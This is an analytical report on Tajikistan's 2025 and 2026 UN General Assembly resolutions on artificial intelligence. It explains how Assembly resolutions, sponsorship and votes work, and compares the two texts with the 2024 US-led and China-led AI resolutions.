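# Tajikistan's UN General Assembly Resolutions on Artificial Intelligence

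## How General Assembly resolutions work, and the two AI resolutions of 2024

Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, has initiated at least two resolutions on artificial intelligence in the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly adopted the first, the Central Asia resolution, on 25 July 2025, as AKIpress reported in *Resolution on AI use for sustainable development in Central Asia* (2025). It concerns what AI could do for the region's development. The Assembly adopted the second, the International Day resolution, on 31 August 2026. It makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, starting in 2027. International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* presents the second resolution as a continuation of Tajikistan's earlier proposals.

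In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. Tajikistan's two later resolutions borrow wording from them.

### What a resolution obliges anyone to do

Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. Its resolutions do not legally bind member states, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for student simulations. A 1986 opinion by the UN's lawyers adds that a recommendation does not bind even the states that voted for it. UNITAR, the UN's training institute for diplomats, reprints the opinion in its *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020). The exceptions concern the UN's internal matters, such as its budget and what each member pays, where a valid decision binds every member, including those that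 opposed it.

A resolution can still give the UN's staff work to do, and it records what governments were willing to agree on at that date. How much work it assigns and how much agreement it records depend on the drafting.

Most resolutions have a preamble, which gives reasons, followed by numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly takes action or makes requests. A principle that appears only in the preamble is a reason for those requests, not a request itself.

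The verbs in the operative part of a resolution differ in effect. "Decides" suits things the Assembly can do alone. In an invented draft in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' General Assembly handbook, for example, the Assembly decides to declare an International Year of Chocolate. Once such a text passes, the year exists without any action by governments. With "calls upon" and "encourages", the Assembly addresses others, usually the member states. "Calls upon" is firmer and "encourages" leaves more room, but a government can disregard both without breaking any law. "Requests" has more practical effect when directed at the Secretary-General, because someone has to write the requested report. According to the Swiss handbook, UN practice also treats such a request as an implicit request to put the subject on the agenda of a later session.

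"Notes" and "takes note of" are the weakest terms. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), adopted on 7 September as decision 55/488, defines them as neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval. When the Assembly "notes" a government's project, it acknowledges the project without endorsing it.

Qualifiers can weaken a strong verb. "Where appropriate", for example, lets each state judge whether the request applies to it. According to the Swiss handbook, sponsors sometimes write "within available resources" to avoid a formal estimate of their resolution's cost.

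### Sponsors, consensus and votes

Usually one member state writes the first draft and becomes its main sponsor. In the plenary, where the full Assembly meets rather than one of its committees, the sponsor normally negotiates the text with other delegations before submitting it. The secretariat then issues the draft under a number such as A/78/L.49, where 78 is the number of the Assembly's annual session and L stands for "limited distribution".

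Other states can back the draft as co-sponsors. Under the United Nations' *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals*, delegations sign up through an online portal, and the draft lists those that did so before it was submitted. The list stays open until adoption, and delegates in the hall can still join by pressing a button at their seats. After that, no state can add or withdraw its name. The published resolution does not list sponsors, so readers have to look up the record of the draft to find them.

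The United Nations' *Action Phase*, another part of the guide for student simulations, equates co-sponsorship with strong support. That seems fair for a state that signs early, while the sponsors are still settling the wording. A state that joins at the last minute commits itself to much less, but it still gives up the usual chance to voice reservations, because the Assembly's rules bar sponsors from taking the floor to explain their vote or position.

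By default, the Assembly adopts drafts without a vote unless a state asks for one. Roughly 80% of resolutions pass this way. Diplomats call this adoption by consensus, which means only that no state objected strongly enough to demand a vote. Some states may still dislike parts of the text and say so afterwards.

A single state can break consensus by asking for a vote, but that alone does not block the resolution. On most subjects, a resolution needs only a simple majority of the states voting yes or no, and abstentions do not count. A government that knows it will lose may still want a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice. The UN guide mentions several motives, including showing how strongly a government feels and exposing how isolated another government is.

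Dissociation is a milder way to object. A state lets the text pass, then formally declares that it does not accept a particular paragraph or reference. According to a United Nations press release, Türkiye's delegate explained her country's position on a resolution about chemical munitions dumped at sea and dissociated from its references to international instruments that Türkiye has not joined.

Governments negotiate the wording of non-binding resolutions carefully because later resolutions reuse it. Negotiators who cannot agree on new wording fall back on "agreed language", phrases the Assembly has already adopted. Phrases adopted by consensus carry more weight than those adopted by vote. C-Fam's *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, an advocacy group's explainer, adds that a paragraph on which a state has entered a reservation no longer strictly counts as agreed. A government that objects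 to a phrase may be trying to keep it out of later resolutions.

### The US-led resolution of March 2024

The US draft, A/78/L.49, is dated 11 March 2024. The UN library's record of it, catalogued as the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists 55 initial sponsors from every continent, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and South Africa. Uzbekistan was the only Central Asian state on the list, which did not include Tajikistan. In the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published, the United States and its 54 co-sponsors described the aim as "a shared approach to AI systems".

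Ten days later, on 21 March, the Assembly adopted the text without a vote as resolution 78/265, its first on AI. By then many more states had joined, including Tajikistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan, China and India. The library's list has 123 states after removing a few duplicates. Mishra's UN News report, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, gives the number as more than 120.

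*UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), available in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, depends heavily on its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The phrase covers systems "in the non-military domain" that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical and protective of privacy, and that respect human rights from the earliest design stage until they are permanently shut down. A subordinate clause in the preamble therefore excludes military AI. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador who introduced the draft, told the Assembly she hoped the negotiations could be a model for later talks on responsible military use.

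Most of the safeguards are in one long operative paragraph with 17 items. Developers and governments should test systems for risks before deployment, and users and outsiders should have a way to report flaws, misuse and incidents. Where technically feasible, watermarks or labels should help people recognise AI-generated content. Other items deal with bias in training data, personal data, copyright, effects on jobs, and human review of automated decisions, with redress for people harmed by those decisions. The list covers most of what governments in early 2024 thought good AI policy should contain. However, the paragraph only "encourages" these measures, "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities and circumstances", so a state that implemented none of them would not be in breach of any obligation.

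The Assembly went further on human rights. It called upon states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be run without breaking international human rights law or that put people's rights at undue risk. This is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition. The paragraph does not specify who decides which systems it covers, so that judgement stays with the governments and companies that use them.

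The operative part begins with the digital divide, the gap in access to technology between and within countries. The Assembly "resolves" to bridge it and calls upon states to help developing countries with connectivity, research funding, technical expertise, and access to data and computing power. It also asks for technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", which means the technology's owner has to consent. In a separate paragraph, the Assembly urges states to share good practice on data governance and to cooperate on trusted flows of data across borders.

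### The China-led resolution of July 2024

China's draft, A/78/L.86, followed on 25 June 2024. It was about capacity-building, the UN's term for help with the skills, institutions, data and computing power that countries need to use AI. The UN General Assembly record lists 28 initial sponsors, none of them Western. They included Cuba, Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. This time Kazakhstan was the only Central Asian state among the initial sponsors.

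On 1 July the Assembly adopted the text by consensus as resolution 78/311. The final list of sponsors, again without duplicates, has 143 states, including the United States, Russia, most of Europe and Tajikistan, which was a late addition. *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat, puts the number of sponsors at more than 140.

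Nearly all of the 15 operative paragraphs in the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* concern capacity-building. The Assembly encourages states to include AI capacity-building in their national development plans. It encourages richer states, and developing ones that can afford it, to offer training, technical assistance, policy exchanges, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. It also says developing countries should use UN help in preparing national AI strategies. Tajikistan has since proposed to host a regional AI centre in its capital, Dushanbe.

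In the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session on the particular difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity, and to make recommendations. The report had to be produced "within existing resources", so the request came with no new funding.

Equal access is the text's central political theme, but the wording is more cautious than that suggests. The statement that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI is in the preamble, followed in the same sentence by a reference to respecting intellectual property rights. The nearest equivalent in the operative part is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

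China invoked that phrase against the United States on the day of adoption. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role, then criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. In his view, the US measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had co-sponsored the text containing the phrase, so presumably the two governments understood it differently, as is common with texts adopted by consensus.

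### What separates the texts, and where Tajikistan stood

Fu called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as about capacity-building. They also differ in how they treat risk. The US-led resolution, adopted in March, lists specific harms from badly designed or misused AI, including discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, intrusion on privacy, accidents, and greater threats from malicious actors. The corresponding passage in the China-led resolution, adopted in July, refers only to "potential risks and challenges". Both mention respect for human rights several times, but only the US-led resolution includes an appeal to stop using AI systems incompatible with those rights and a detailed list of safeguards. Aid to developing countries is one of several concerns in the US-led resolution and takes up most of the China-led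 one.

The two resolutions still overlap considerably. The July text reaffirms the March one by number and reuses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", along with much of its definition. Both tie AI to the 17 Sustainable Development Goals of the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 development plan, and both call for linguistic diversity in the training data for large language models. Both also leave out weapons. China's July text is blunter about this, stating that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Fu told reporters that military AI mattered too, and that China supported the idea of a separate resolution on it.

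Tajikistan co-sponsored both resolutions but was not on the first list of sponsors for either, whereas Uzbekistan had signed up early for one draft and Kazakhstan for the other. The lists give little evidence that Tajikistan was balancing between Washington and Beijing, since more than a hundred states sponsored both texts, including all five Central Asian countries. The states that sponsored only one stand out more. India, Lithuania and the Philippines sponsored only the American text, while Cuba, Iran and Russia sponsored only the Chinese one. The lists don't show whether Tajikistan contributed any wording to either text, but a year later it was leading a draft of its own.

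By then, anyone who wanted to write a third resolution could draw on the agreed language of the first two. The cooperation that produced them was less durable, since the US later changed its attitude to UN work on AI.

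## Tajikistan's case, and what the July 2025 resolution on Central Asia says

Emomali Rahmon, Tajikistan's president, proposed the third resolution on 24 September 2024, less than three months after the Assembly adopted China's. He did so in the General Debate, the annual round of speeches by heads of state and ministers. The United Nations' video of the speech, *Tajikistan* (2024), lasts just under 21 minutes, and three sentences of the speech are about AI.

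In those sentences Rahmon told the Assembly that digital technologies and AI could help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, and that Tajikistan was gradually going digital under a national strategy. He proposed a "special resolution" on how AI could create opportunities for social and economic development in Central Asia and speed up progress on the goals. He did not outline the resolution's contents, and he did not mention a regional AI centre or any danger from the technology.

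Rahmon made the proposal right after discussing money for development. Citing the UN Secretary-General, he had warned that the world would reach only 17% of the goals by 2030, and had asked international lenders to keep financing countries in need. He then presented AI as another way to catch up.

Tajikistan had already initiated the Assembly resolution that made 2025 the International Year of Glaciers' Preservation. In the same speech, Rahmon proposed another resolution, on a decade of promoting peace for future generations.

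### The argument for a resolution on Central Asia

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan made a fuller argument in their joint draft, the UN General Assembly's *Role of artificial intelligence in creating new opportunities for sustainable development* (2025), numbered A/79/L.94 and dated 11 June 2025. In the preamble, they argue that many developing countries, including their own, lack digital connections, education and expertise. That leaves them less ready to use AI, which can widen the gap between them and countries that already have these things. They say closing the gap takes public and private money, shared knowledge, technology transfer and training, all in line with each country's own priorities.

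Tajikistan's delegate emphasized the region's strengths when introducing the draft on 25 July 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the meeting, the delegate described Central Asia as rich in renewable energy, natural resources and "young tech-savvy talent". The delegate said Tajikistan was developing a "green AI compute hub" that would run on hydro and solar power, and named the chip company NVIDIA, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development as supporters. AI computing uses a great deal of electricity, and Rahmon had told the Assembly the year before that Tajikistan got 98% of its power from rivers.

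The two arguments fit together reasonably well. The shortages are a reason for outsiders to help, and the cheap clean power and young population are a reason to expect that help to succeed. But neither the preamble nor the speech gives figures for how many people in the region lack a connection, how many specialists it has or what the missing infrastructure would cost, so even a donor who fully accepted the argument would not know how much to give or what to fund.

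Tajikistan's state news agency, Khovar, later added a political argument. Its Tajik-language article *ҚАТЪНОМАИ ТАЪРИХӢ БАРОИ ОСИЁИ МАРКАЗӢ* ("Historic resolution for Central Asia", 2026) describes a global debate on AI dominated by a few advanced economies. By Khovar's account, Rahmon wanted a region of about 80 million people to enter the AI age together and on its own terms. He had not put it that way in 2024, but this is probably the best explanation of why Tajikistan wanted a regional resolution when it had already co-sponsored two global ones.

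### From draft to resolution 79/322

At the meeting, a secretariat official read out 53 additional names of sponsors of the draft, and seven delegations joined from the floor. Morocco and Gambia each appear twice in the transcript, so the total is 63 states, including the original five. But speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and it may have misheard Germany and the first mention of Morocco, which break the list's alphabetical order, so "about 60" is a safer figure.

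That is roughly half the number of states that sponsored the US-led resolution, and less than half the number that sponsored the China-led one. The sponsors included China, Russia, India, Brazil, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, but only a handful of EU members. The United States, Britain, France and Japan did not sponsor it. Declining to sponsor the resolution doesn't necessarily mean opposing it, since the rest of the world has less reason to sign a text about five countries.

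The Assembly adopted the draft unchanged and without a vote. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025), a table of that session's decisions, lists it as resolution 79/322.

No state asked for a vote on the Central Asian text, although the United States and Argentina afterwards dissociated themselves from parts of its preamble. Two other resolutions that day, on parliaments and on a culture of peace, went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*. Each passed with about 150 states in favour and the United States against.

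Khovar nevertheless reported in November 2026 that all 193 member states had accepted the resolution "without any objection", and called it the newest chapter of international law on AI. Statements from the United States and Argentina contradict the claim that no one objected. Calling the resolution law is also wrong if "law" means something that binds states, because the resolution is a recommendation.

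### What the preamble covers

In the preamble, which is longer than the operative part, the Assembly limits the resolution to AI capacity-building "in the non-military domain" and adds that the text "does not touch upon the development or use" of AI for military purposes. As in 2024, this kept a contentious subject out of the negotiation. It also means the five governments made no commitments about their own armed forces.

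The Assembly then commends the five Central Asian countries, which sponsored the resolution, for their "significant efforts". It lists Tajikistan's strategy for AI development until 2040, Uzbekistan's 2024 strategy, and Kazakhstan's "concept" for 2024 to 2029, along with two technology parks, the Astana Hub in Kazakhstan and the High-Technology Park of Kyrgyzstan. The text lists no strategy or park for Turkmenistan, but a separate paragraph mentions a conference on AI in education that its capital, Ashgabat, was due to host in late August 2025. The resolution therefore mentions at least one item from each sponsor, which may have made it easier for all five to sign.

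Human rights appear only in the preamble, where the Assembly recalls the Universal Declaration and reaffirms earlier resolutions on privacy and on rights in digital technology. The word "risk" does not occur in the text.

### The seven operative paragraphs

In paragraph 1, the Assembly encourages all governments, especially those of developed countries and of developing countries "in a position to do so", to cooperate more on capacity-building. It suggests policy exchanges, technical assistance, workforce training, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres, courses, seminars and workshops. The paragraph does not mention Central Asia, so a government could follow it fully by helping another region.

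In paragraph 2, the Assembly encourages the Central Asian countries to develop "appropriate metrics and mechanisms", nationally and regionally, to support responsible and inclusive AI and to evaluate what AI does for sustainable development. This is the only task in the resolution for the five sponsors alone. Carrying it out would produce some of the numbers their case lacks, but the paragraph sets no deadline and does not require them to report to anyone.

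In paragraph 3, the Assembly encourages "the development of international partnerships" for education and training, for access to open AI models, training data and computing power, and for bringing small businesses into the digital economy. It does not specify who should form these partnerships. It also notes the initiative for a centre in Dushanbe. In paragraph 4, it notes that Central Asia is formulating "regional self-regulatory measures" for AI, without requesting any action.

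The other three paragraphs are about the UN. In paragraph 5 the Assembly invites UN agencies, programmes and funds to help member states, including those in Central Asia, design capacity-building programmes, and to encourage partnerships with business that would bring in extra money. They are to act "within their respective mandates", so they gain no new powers. In paragraph 6 the Assembly supports a central, coordinating role for the UN in international development cooperation, without mentioning AI. In paragraph 7 it calls upon the UN system to step up practical cooperation on AI capacity-building, through voluntary and transparent arrangements that give developing countries a meaningful part.

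The firmest verb in the resolution is "calls upon", in that last paragraph. The Assembly does not "decide" or "request" anything. The resolution commits no money and, unlike the China-led resolution, does not ask the Secretary-General for a report. Whether it had any effect depended on what the five governments, the UN agencies and willing donors chose to do.

### The Dushanbe centre, in the text and in the news

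Officials and journalists described the resolution as stronger than its text, especially on the regional AI centre in Dushanbe. The resolution mentions the centre only in the second half of paragraph 3, where the Assembly "notes the initiative on the establishment" of the centre, which is meant to contribute "among other things" to new opportunities for sustainable development. The Assembly uses warmer verbs elsewhere, commending the region's AI efforts and supporting the UN's coordinating role. Negotiation may explain the neutral "notes", since the United States told the Assembly just after adoption that it did not support the centre.

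Tajikistan's delegate stayed fairly close to the text when introducing it, describing the resolution as one that "acknowledges the initiative". The delegate went on to list five jobs for the centre:

- running joint education programmes and supporting start-ups;
- launching research among the region's universities and laboratories;
- setting up a shared network of data centres;
- bringing national systems for monitoring AI into line with one another;
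- working with international partners on global AI initiatives.

Some of these have loose parallels in the resolution, such as its general encouragement of training and research. The Assembly did not assign any of them to the centre, and a shared network of data centres does not appear in the text.

This caution was gone by the next day. Khovar's *UN General Assembly Adopts Historic Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Initiated by Tajikistan* (2025) describes the centre as one of the resolution's "key mechanisms" and repeats the five jobs. AKIpress attributed much the same account to the foreign ministry. Azernews' *UN General Assembly adopts AI resolution initiated by Tajikistan* (2025), which also cites the ministry, states that the resolution "includes the establishment" of the centre. The body of The Times of Central Asia's *UN Adopts AI Resolution for Central Asia at Tajikistan’s Initiative*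 (2025) correctly refers to a "proposal", but a heading above it describes the centre as "to Be Established in Dushanbe". The article also presents "safe, trustworthy, and transparent AI systems" as a quotation from the resolution, which it is not. These reports agree because they share one official source, so they are not independent evidence for the claim.

Rahmon gave the best evidence against the stronger reading, that the Assembly had already set up the centre. At the General Debate in September 2025, two months after the resolution was adopted, he thanked member states for it and then said, "We believe it is advisable to create" a regional centre in Dushanbe, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency. The United Nations summary of the speech also describes the centre in the conditional, as something that "would" help joint projects.

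The claim had grown again by November 2026, when Khovar wrote that the resolution sets out a framework for cooperation in four areas and provides for a single regional platform in Dushanbe, with shared computing infrastructure. According to the agency, this makes Dushanbe the region's coordinating centre for AI and reflects the confidence of its neighbours.

The point about the neighbours has some substance. Before the draft was submitted, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan all put their names to it, and it names Dushanbe as the centre's site. Kazakhstan could have argued for Astana, whose technology hub the preamble mentions. Tajikistan can fairly tell donors that the whole region accepted the project's inclusion in a UN text. But the four did not agree to join the centre, pay for it or let it coordinate their policies.

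### The claim about self-regulation

The foreign ministry also claimed, according to AKIpress, that the resolution brings the world closer to agreeing on what ethical and safe AI requires, including "self-regulation mechanisms" within countries and across regions. Khovar added that the approach would serve as a model for other regions.

Paragraph 4 supports very little of this. In it, the Assembly notes the "formulation" of regional self-regulatory measures, meaning that some are being drafted, but does not endorse them, ask for more or recommend them to other regions. The paragraph does not specify what the measures are or who would regulate themselves. "Self-regulation" usually means that companies write and police their own rules, but "regional" self-regulation could also mean that Central Asian governments set standards without outside supervision. Nothing else in the resolution settles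 which one the sponsors meant. The word "ethical", prominent in the ministry's account, is not in the text.

Paragraph 2 comes closest to the ministry's claim. It encourages mechanisms "at the national and regional levels", but these are for supporting and evaluating AI, and the paragraph does not mention self-regulation. The official account seems to combine the two paragraphs.

### How much of the wording is new

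Much of the rest comes from the two 2024 resolutions. The table lists the main phrases of the Central Asia resolution with their likely sources.

| Wording in the Central Asia resolution | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (preamble, paragraph 4) | US-led text, later reused in the China-led one |
| Regulatory and governance approaches that create an "enabling ecosystem" (preamble) | US-led text |
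| Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" (preamble, paragraph 1) | US-led text |
| "does not touch upon the development or use" of AI for military purposes (preamble) | China-led text, with "upon" added |
| Public and private financing, knowledge-sharing and capacity-building assistance (preamble) | China-led text |
| Policy exchanges, technical assistance, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres (paragraph 1) | China-led text |
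| Open models, open training data and compute (paragraph 3) | Neither; the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 |
| National AI strategies and technology parks (preamble) | New |
| Metrics for AI's effect on development in Central Asia (paragraph 2) | New |
| The Dushanbe centre (paragraph 3) | New |
| "regional self-regulatory measures" (paragraph 4) | New |

Most of what the 2025 resolution borrows from the US-led text is governance vocabulary. *UNGA steers use of safe secure trustworthy AI for sustainable development*, a news item from the sustainable development institute IISD, quotes the 2024 appeal to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", and the same words appear in the preamble of the Central Asian resolution. They carry somewhat less force there because the preamble only gives reasons, whereas the US-led resolution had them in its operative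 part.

The sponsors took their central argument from the China-led text. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), a legal news report, summarises China's argument that a widening digital divide calls for shared knowledge, public and private funding, and capacity-building assistance for developing countries. The 2025 preamble has the same elements in nearly the same order. The sponsors repeatedly added "including Central Asian countries" to its references to "developing countries". This changes little in practice, because the five Central Asian countries could already ask for help as developing countries under the 2024 texts.

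The part of paragraph 3 about open models and computing power follows the Global Digital Compact nearly word for word, although it looks new compared with the 2024 resolutions. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of UN goals that the Assembly adopted two days before Rahmon made his proposal.

The resolution also omits the long list of safeguards in AGORA's copy of the US-led text and the appeal to stop using AI systems that cannot respect human rights. Its preamble reaffirms the US-led resolution by number, which could explain why the sponsors did not repeat the safeguards. It is harder to see why they dropped the call, made in both 2024 texts, for more languages in AI training data, since speakers of Tajik, Kyrgyz or Turkmen would have had more to gain from it than most.

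Very little of the resolution is new, and most of the new text describes the region rather than requesting action. The only new request is paragraph 2, which the five sponsors addressed to themselves. The references to the centre and to self-regulation put two Tajik priorities into an Assembly text for the first time, which has some diplomatic value because Tajikistan can cite them in later drafts. The reference to the centre will be harder to reuse as agreed language because the United States put its opposition on the record the same day.

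## The August 2026 vote on an international AI day, and the objections to both resolutions

Thirteen months after the Central Asia resolution, Tajikistan brought a second AI resolution to the General Assembly, this one global in scope. The Assembly adopted it on 31 August 2026 by 144 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Most of the criticism that afternoon was about the UN creating yet another international day, and very little was about AI.

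### What the resolution proclaims

The text came before the Assembly as draft A/80/L.106, under the agenda item on sustainable development. The UN assigns a resolution its final number after adoption. This one is in the 80 series, for the Assembly's eightieth session, but neither the UN transcript of the meeting nor the Tajik foreign ministry's announcement includes the full number. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, as it did the 2025 transcript.

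The resolution's main decision is to make 31 August the International Day from 2027. Tajikistan's ambassador told the Assembly that the proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project dates from 31 August 1955 and introduced the term "artificial intelligence". News Central Asia, a regional news site, notes that American scientists wrote the 1955 proposal.

Much of the rest repeats the 2025 resolution without the references to Central Asia. The partnerships the ambassador described, for training, computing power and small businesses, match paragraph 3 of that resolution, except that the ambassador did not mention the Dushanbe centre. Tajikistan may have judged that a global text would do better without the centre, since the United States had opposed it the year before.

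The ambassador read operative paragraph 4 aloud in full. Its first half is close to a copy of paragraph 5 from 2025, the invitation to UN agencies to help with capacity-building. The second half is new and invites four UN bodies to support the annual observance:

- the International Telecommunication Union (ITU);
- the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies;
- the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries;
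- UNESCO.

The resolution uses the mild verb "invites", and the four agencies are to act within their existing mandates. Khovar's *По инициативе Таджикистана ООН объявила 31 августа Международным днём* (2026), the state news agency's report of the adoption, describes the invitation as a "call" to the agencies.

Fifteen states, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan, became sponsors between the draft's submission and the meeting. Another 14, including Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Fiji, joined during the meeting. There were about half as many late sponsors as in 2025, and none of the 29 was a Western government. The total number of sponsors is unclear because the transcript omits the names already printed on the draft. Uzbekistan's late sponsorship shows that the five Central Asian governments did not submit this text together, although they had done so with the first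 one.

### Tajikistan's argument for a fixed date

In the Assembly, Tajikistan mostly repeated its development argument from 2025. The ambassador added that the day would provide "a practical platform for cooperation", with training courses, seminars, workshops and exchanges of good practice.

In a commentary on 14 November 2026, Khovar argued that AI is developing many times faster than the rules for its use, and that no single summit, law or jurisdiction can close the gap. The agency said the world needs a fixed, recurring date when governments must reassess how far the technology has gone and whether the safeguards have kept up. It also defended the choice of 31 August, arguing that international days usually mark a treaty, a national milestone or a loss, while this date belongs to the field of AI and to no state, alliance or corporation.

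This argument has some merit, since a recurring date gives officials a reason to revisit a subject they would otherwise leave alone, and Tajikistan did not choose a date from its own history. But the commentary also treats the day as creating duties, one for each adjective in its name. In its reading, "safe" requires developers to assess risks before deployment, "secure" requires systems to withstand failures, attacks and misuse, and "trustworthy" requires decisions that people can explain and check, with clear responsibility for the consequences. These readings are sensible, and the US-led resolution of 2024 has similar ones. However, the ambassador's summary of the new text did not mention any specific safeguard or anyone responsible for a yearly assessment. The resolution is a recommendation, so it could not oblige governments to carry one out.

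### How the vote went

The draft had already passed a silence procedure, in which the sponsor circulates a final text and treats it as agreed if no state objects by a deadline. Tajikistan's ambassador still seemed to expect a vote, and asked delegations to support the draft "should a vote be requested".

Delegates first objected to changes UN editors had made to the opening paragraph of the preamble, which reaffirms the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. The ambassador asked for the agreed wording to be restored. Iran's delegate called changes after the silence procedure "unacceptable" and demanded to know who had made them. The secretariat blamed a technical error, apologised and said the corrected text was now online. Iran took the floor twice over this, which suggests how closely some delegations guard agreed language, even in a text about a commemorative day.

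The presiding officer then announced a request for a recorded vote without saying who had made it. Of the 193 member states, 149 took part. The United States explained afterwards that it had voted no. The officer read out only the totals, and neither the transcript nor the report by the Uzbek news site Kun.uz identifies the other state that voted no or the three that abstained. Mexico and Paraguay said they had voted in favour. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Argentina criticised parts of the text or its context without saying how they had voted.

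Several outlets left out the opposition. On 1 September the Tajik news site Pressa.tj wrongly said in a headline that the Assembly had accepted the president's initiative "unanimously". News Central Asia gave the 144 votes in favour but omitted the two against. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, citing Tajikistan's foreign ministry, reported the adoption without any figures. Kun.uz's *BMT Bosh Assambleyasi uchta yangi xalqaro kunni eʼlon qildi* (2026) did report both the US vote and the other governments' complaints.

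The total of 144 does not look like strong support for Tajikistan's AI policy when compared with other votes on international days. The March figures below come from EDA's *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes in the same session. The August figures come from the UN transcript.

| Proposed day | Date of vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
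|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Coffee Day | 10 March 2026 | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| International Wellness Day | 10 March 2026 | 143 | 1 | 0 |
| International Day of Greening the Planet | 31 August 2026 | 140 | 1 | 3 |
| International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI | 31 August 2026 | 144 | 2 | 3 |

The resolution on an international AI day received slightly less support than the one on a coffee day. Most governments seem willing to vote for almost any harmless observance, so the result is weak evidence of what they think of Tajikistan's approach to AI. US opposition persuaded hardly any governments to vote no.

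### Too many international days

The UN observed 218 international days by late 2025, according to *The UN’s “International Days” Range from the Sublime to the Ridiculous* (2025), a survey by the news agency IPS. They include days for women's rights, tuna, bicycles, potatoes and the Arabian leopard. Kun.uz puts the number at 111 without explaining its figure. It may be counting only the days that the Assembly proclaimed.

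Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, recognised the importance of AI but said the three governments were worried about the cumulative burden of observances on an organisation short of money. It referred to New Zealand's statement on their behalf earlier in the meeting, about Kazakhstan's proposed day for greening the planet. New Zealand had argued that the burden falls hardest on small and medium-sized delegations, which have few diplomats to negotiate each text and attend each event. This argument is awkward for Tajikistan, whose case rests on the needs of countries with limited capacity.

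Member states had also already agreed, in resolution 79/327 on making the Assembly work better, to suspend consideration of new observances during the eighty-first and eighty-second sessions, as Mexico's delegate reminded the meeting. The eighty-first session opened in September 2026, so Tajikistan's day was adopted in the last days before the pause. A delay of a few weeks would probably have meant a two-year wait. Tajikistan broke no rule by acting when it did, but it relied on an exception that most member states had decided to close.

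New Zealand also objected that Kazakhstan's text lacked a review clause. It said resolution 80/251, which the Assembly adopted in March 2026 by 168 votes to 4 according to the Swiss list, committed states to put such a clause in every new mandate so that the Assembly would later check whether the mandate was worth keeping. Kazakhstan's negotiators had refused to include one. Australia did not raise this objection to the AI day, and asked only in general terms that new resolutions respect such commitments.

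The financial worry was real. In May the UN's top management official told the Assembly's budget committee that the cash in the regular budget was "only sufficient to meet legal obligations through the middle of August", according to the United Nations' *Meetings Coverage*. The Assembly voted on the AI day about two weeks after that date. Still, the day looks cheap. The secretariat read out no cost estimate for it, but did read one out for another draft that afternoon, on indigenous peoples' participation in UN meetings, which included $179,000 for consultants and contractors in 2027. Kazakhstan's delegate promised that only voluntary contributions would pay for the greening day, while Tajikistan's ambassador did not discuss money.

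Low cost does not fully answer the objection, though. Each new day is inexpensive and well meant, so there is rarely a good reason to refuse it on its own, and the calendar fills up. This supports a general rule like the pause more strongly than it supports singling out AI, which deserves governments' attention much more than most subjects already on the calendar.

Mexico voted yes because, its delegate said, AI is one of the most consequential subjects on the international agenda and should be regulated in line with ethics and human rights. But Mexico would have preferred a resolution promoting existing work on the ethical use of AI. Paragraph 4 of Tajikistan's resolution partly addresses this concern by assigning the observance to existing UN bodies instead of creating a new one, though it doesn't specify what those bodies could do on 31 August that they couldn't do on any other day.

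### The American objection to symbolic resolutions

The United States went further than the others. Its delegate said resolutions should "drive outcomes, not just fill calendars", and argued that the AI day distracts the UN from its essential work and does nothing for economic growth. Earlier that afternoon, the delegate had called such observances "juvenile gestures" that make the UN look more like a student simulation.

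The United States voted against the international day for reasons that would have applied equally to a day on any other subject, and its delegate did not criticise anything the text says about AI. Tajikistan had included the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the day's name, a phrase the Assembly began using with the American resolution of 2024.

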